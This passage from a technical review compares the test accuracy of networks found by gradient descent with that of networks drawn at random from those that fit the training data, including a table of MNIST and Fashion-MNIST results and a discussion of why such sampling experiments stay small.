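They varied the network's width in a further task, which was to predict a number from a point's position on a spiral, using 250 training examples. Here they compared the typical network with one trained using Adam, because SGD performed much worse. The typical network's advantage shrank as the width grew from 30 and had disappeared by 1,000, where the network had over a million weights.

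These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein, but the networks were very different. The MNIST network had 362 weights for 250 training images, but each image has ten outputs, so fitting every output exactly would mean meeting 2,500 conditions. SGD may perform poorly in such small networks, which would be consistent with the effect of width.

The limit on the weights may matter too. A classifier with limited weights can reach a very low training loss only by getting most training examples right by a wide margin. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, by contrast, guess and check accepted any network that got the training examples right, however narrowly. Like Chiang and colleagues' comparison at equal loss, the limit on the weights could give random selection wide margins that it would otherwise rarely have.

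Yang and colleagues checked their Wang-Landau estimate for MNIST with an ordinary molecular simulation at low temperature. Test accuracy rose slowly during the simulation to the estimated level. They suggest that optimisers designed to reach typical low-loss networks could improve generalisation without changing the architecture.

### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images in their main experiments and Yang and colleagues used hundreds or thousands in most of theirs. Pakman's group estimated the test accuracy of the typical network that fits the training data for three small convolutional architectures with 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten categories of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They also trained the same architectures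 with Adam, using binary weights to compute outputs and real-valued weights to accumulate updates.

The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network. The gradient descent column shows results from full-batch training, and the last column divides the error rate of random selection by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random selection | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
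|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Across all three networks, gradient descent's lead over random selection shrank from between 17 and 30 points with 30 training images to between 5 and 14 points with 600. But gradient descent stayed ahead in all 36 comparisons, which cover three networks, two datasets, three training-set sizes, and both full and small batches. Between 300 and 600 images, its lead widened again in four of the 12 combinations of network, dataset and batch type.

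The gap should shrink somewhat as accuracy rises, because there is less room for it. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of random selection's error rate to gradient descent's grew for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. These results do not show that random selection would eventually catch up. Full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 settings, which suggests that batch noise was not what put gradient descent ahead.

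Sample size also cannot explain the whole conflict. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the typical network beat SGD on spirals with only 40 training points, close to the number of images Peleg and Hein used. It also beat SGD on MNIST with 250 images, whereas Pakman and colleagues found it 6 to 17 points behind with 300. Network size might also explain some of the conflict, since one MNIST network had 362 weights and the others had more than 75,000. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that the typical network's advantage disappears with width, and Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps only SGD.

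Pakman and colleagues caution that their small binary networks differ from typical networks, which have continuous weights. Gradient descent has to work around the restriction to two weight values, so it might do better relative to random selection when weights are continuous. They also found that the peak of g became sharper with more data, so random selection almost always returned a network with close to the typical accuracy.

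### The probability of drawing a trained network

*Estimating the probability of sampling a trained neural network at random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) examines how likely a random draw is to land on a network like one that training has already produced. Pakman and colleagues point out that this work defines the volume hypothesis by the volume of regions with low training error, whereas their own definition concerns how much of the volume with zero training error also has low test error.

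The probability of a region around a trained network can be used in a PAC-Bayes bound. That probability alone is not enough to determine whether random selection by guess and check would land in the region, because many smaller regions of poorly generalising fits can together have more volume.

### Why the experiments stay small

Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody can feasibly sample at random from all the weights that let a large network fit its training data. If a random network were equally likely to give any labels, drawing random weights until they fit 32 images would take about 2^32 (4.3 billion) draws with two classes and 10^32 with ten. Real networks favour some labellings, which can raise or lower the number of draws needed. Even so, Valle Pérez and colleagues' estimate for 10,000 MNIST images in two classes implies about 10^620 draws.

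Wang-Landau sampling gets further, but every step requires testing the network on the training set and on all 10,000 test images. Pakman and colleagues' walks took about 1.5 million steps an hour. To save time, they covered only networks with at most five training errors and a ten-point range of test accuracy. They also split the range of accuracies among four or six walks, each on its own graphics processor. The longest run still took nearly 27 days, for a network with 151,862 weights and 600 training images. The full CIFAR-10 training set has 83 times as many images.

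The Gaussian process can handle 10,000 images, but only by assuming infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues' method also needs small test sets, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs required. None of these methods has yet measured the typical network that fits the training data for a classifier of ordinary width trained on tens of thousands of images.
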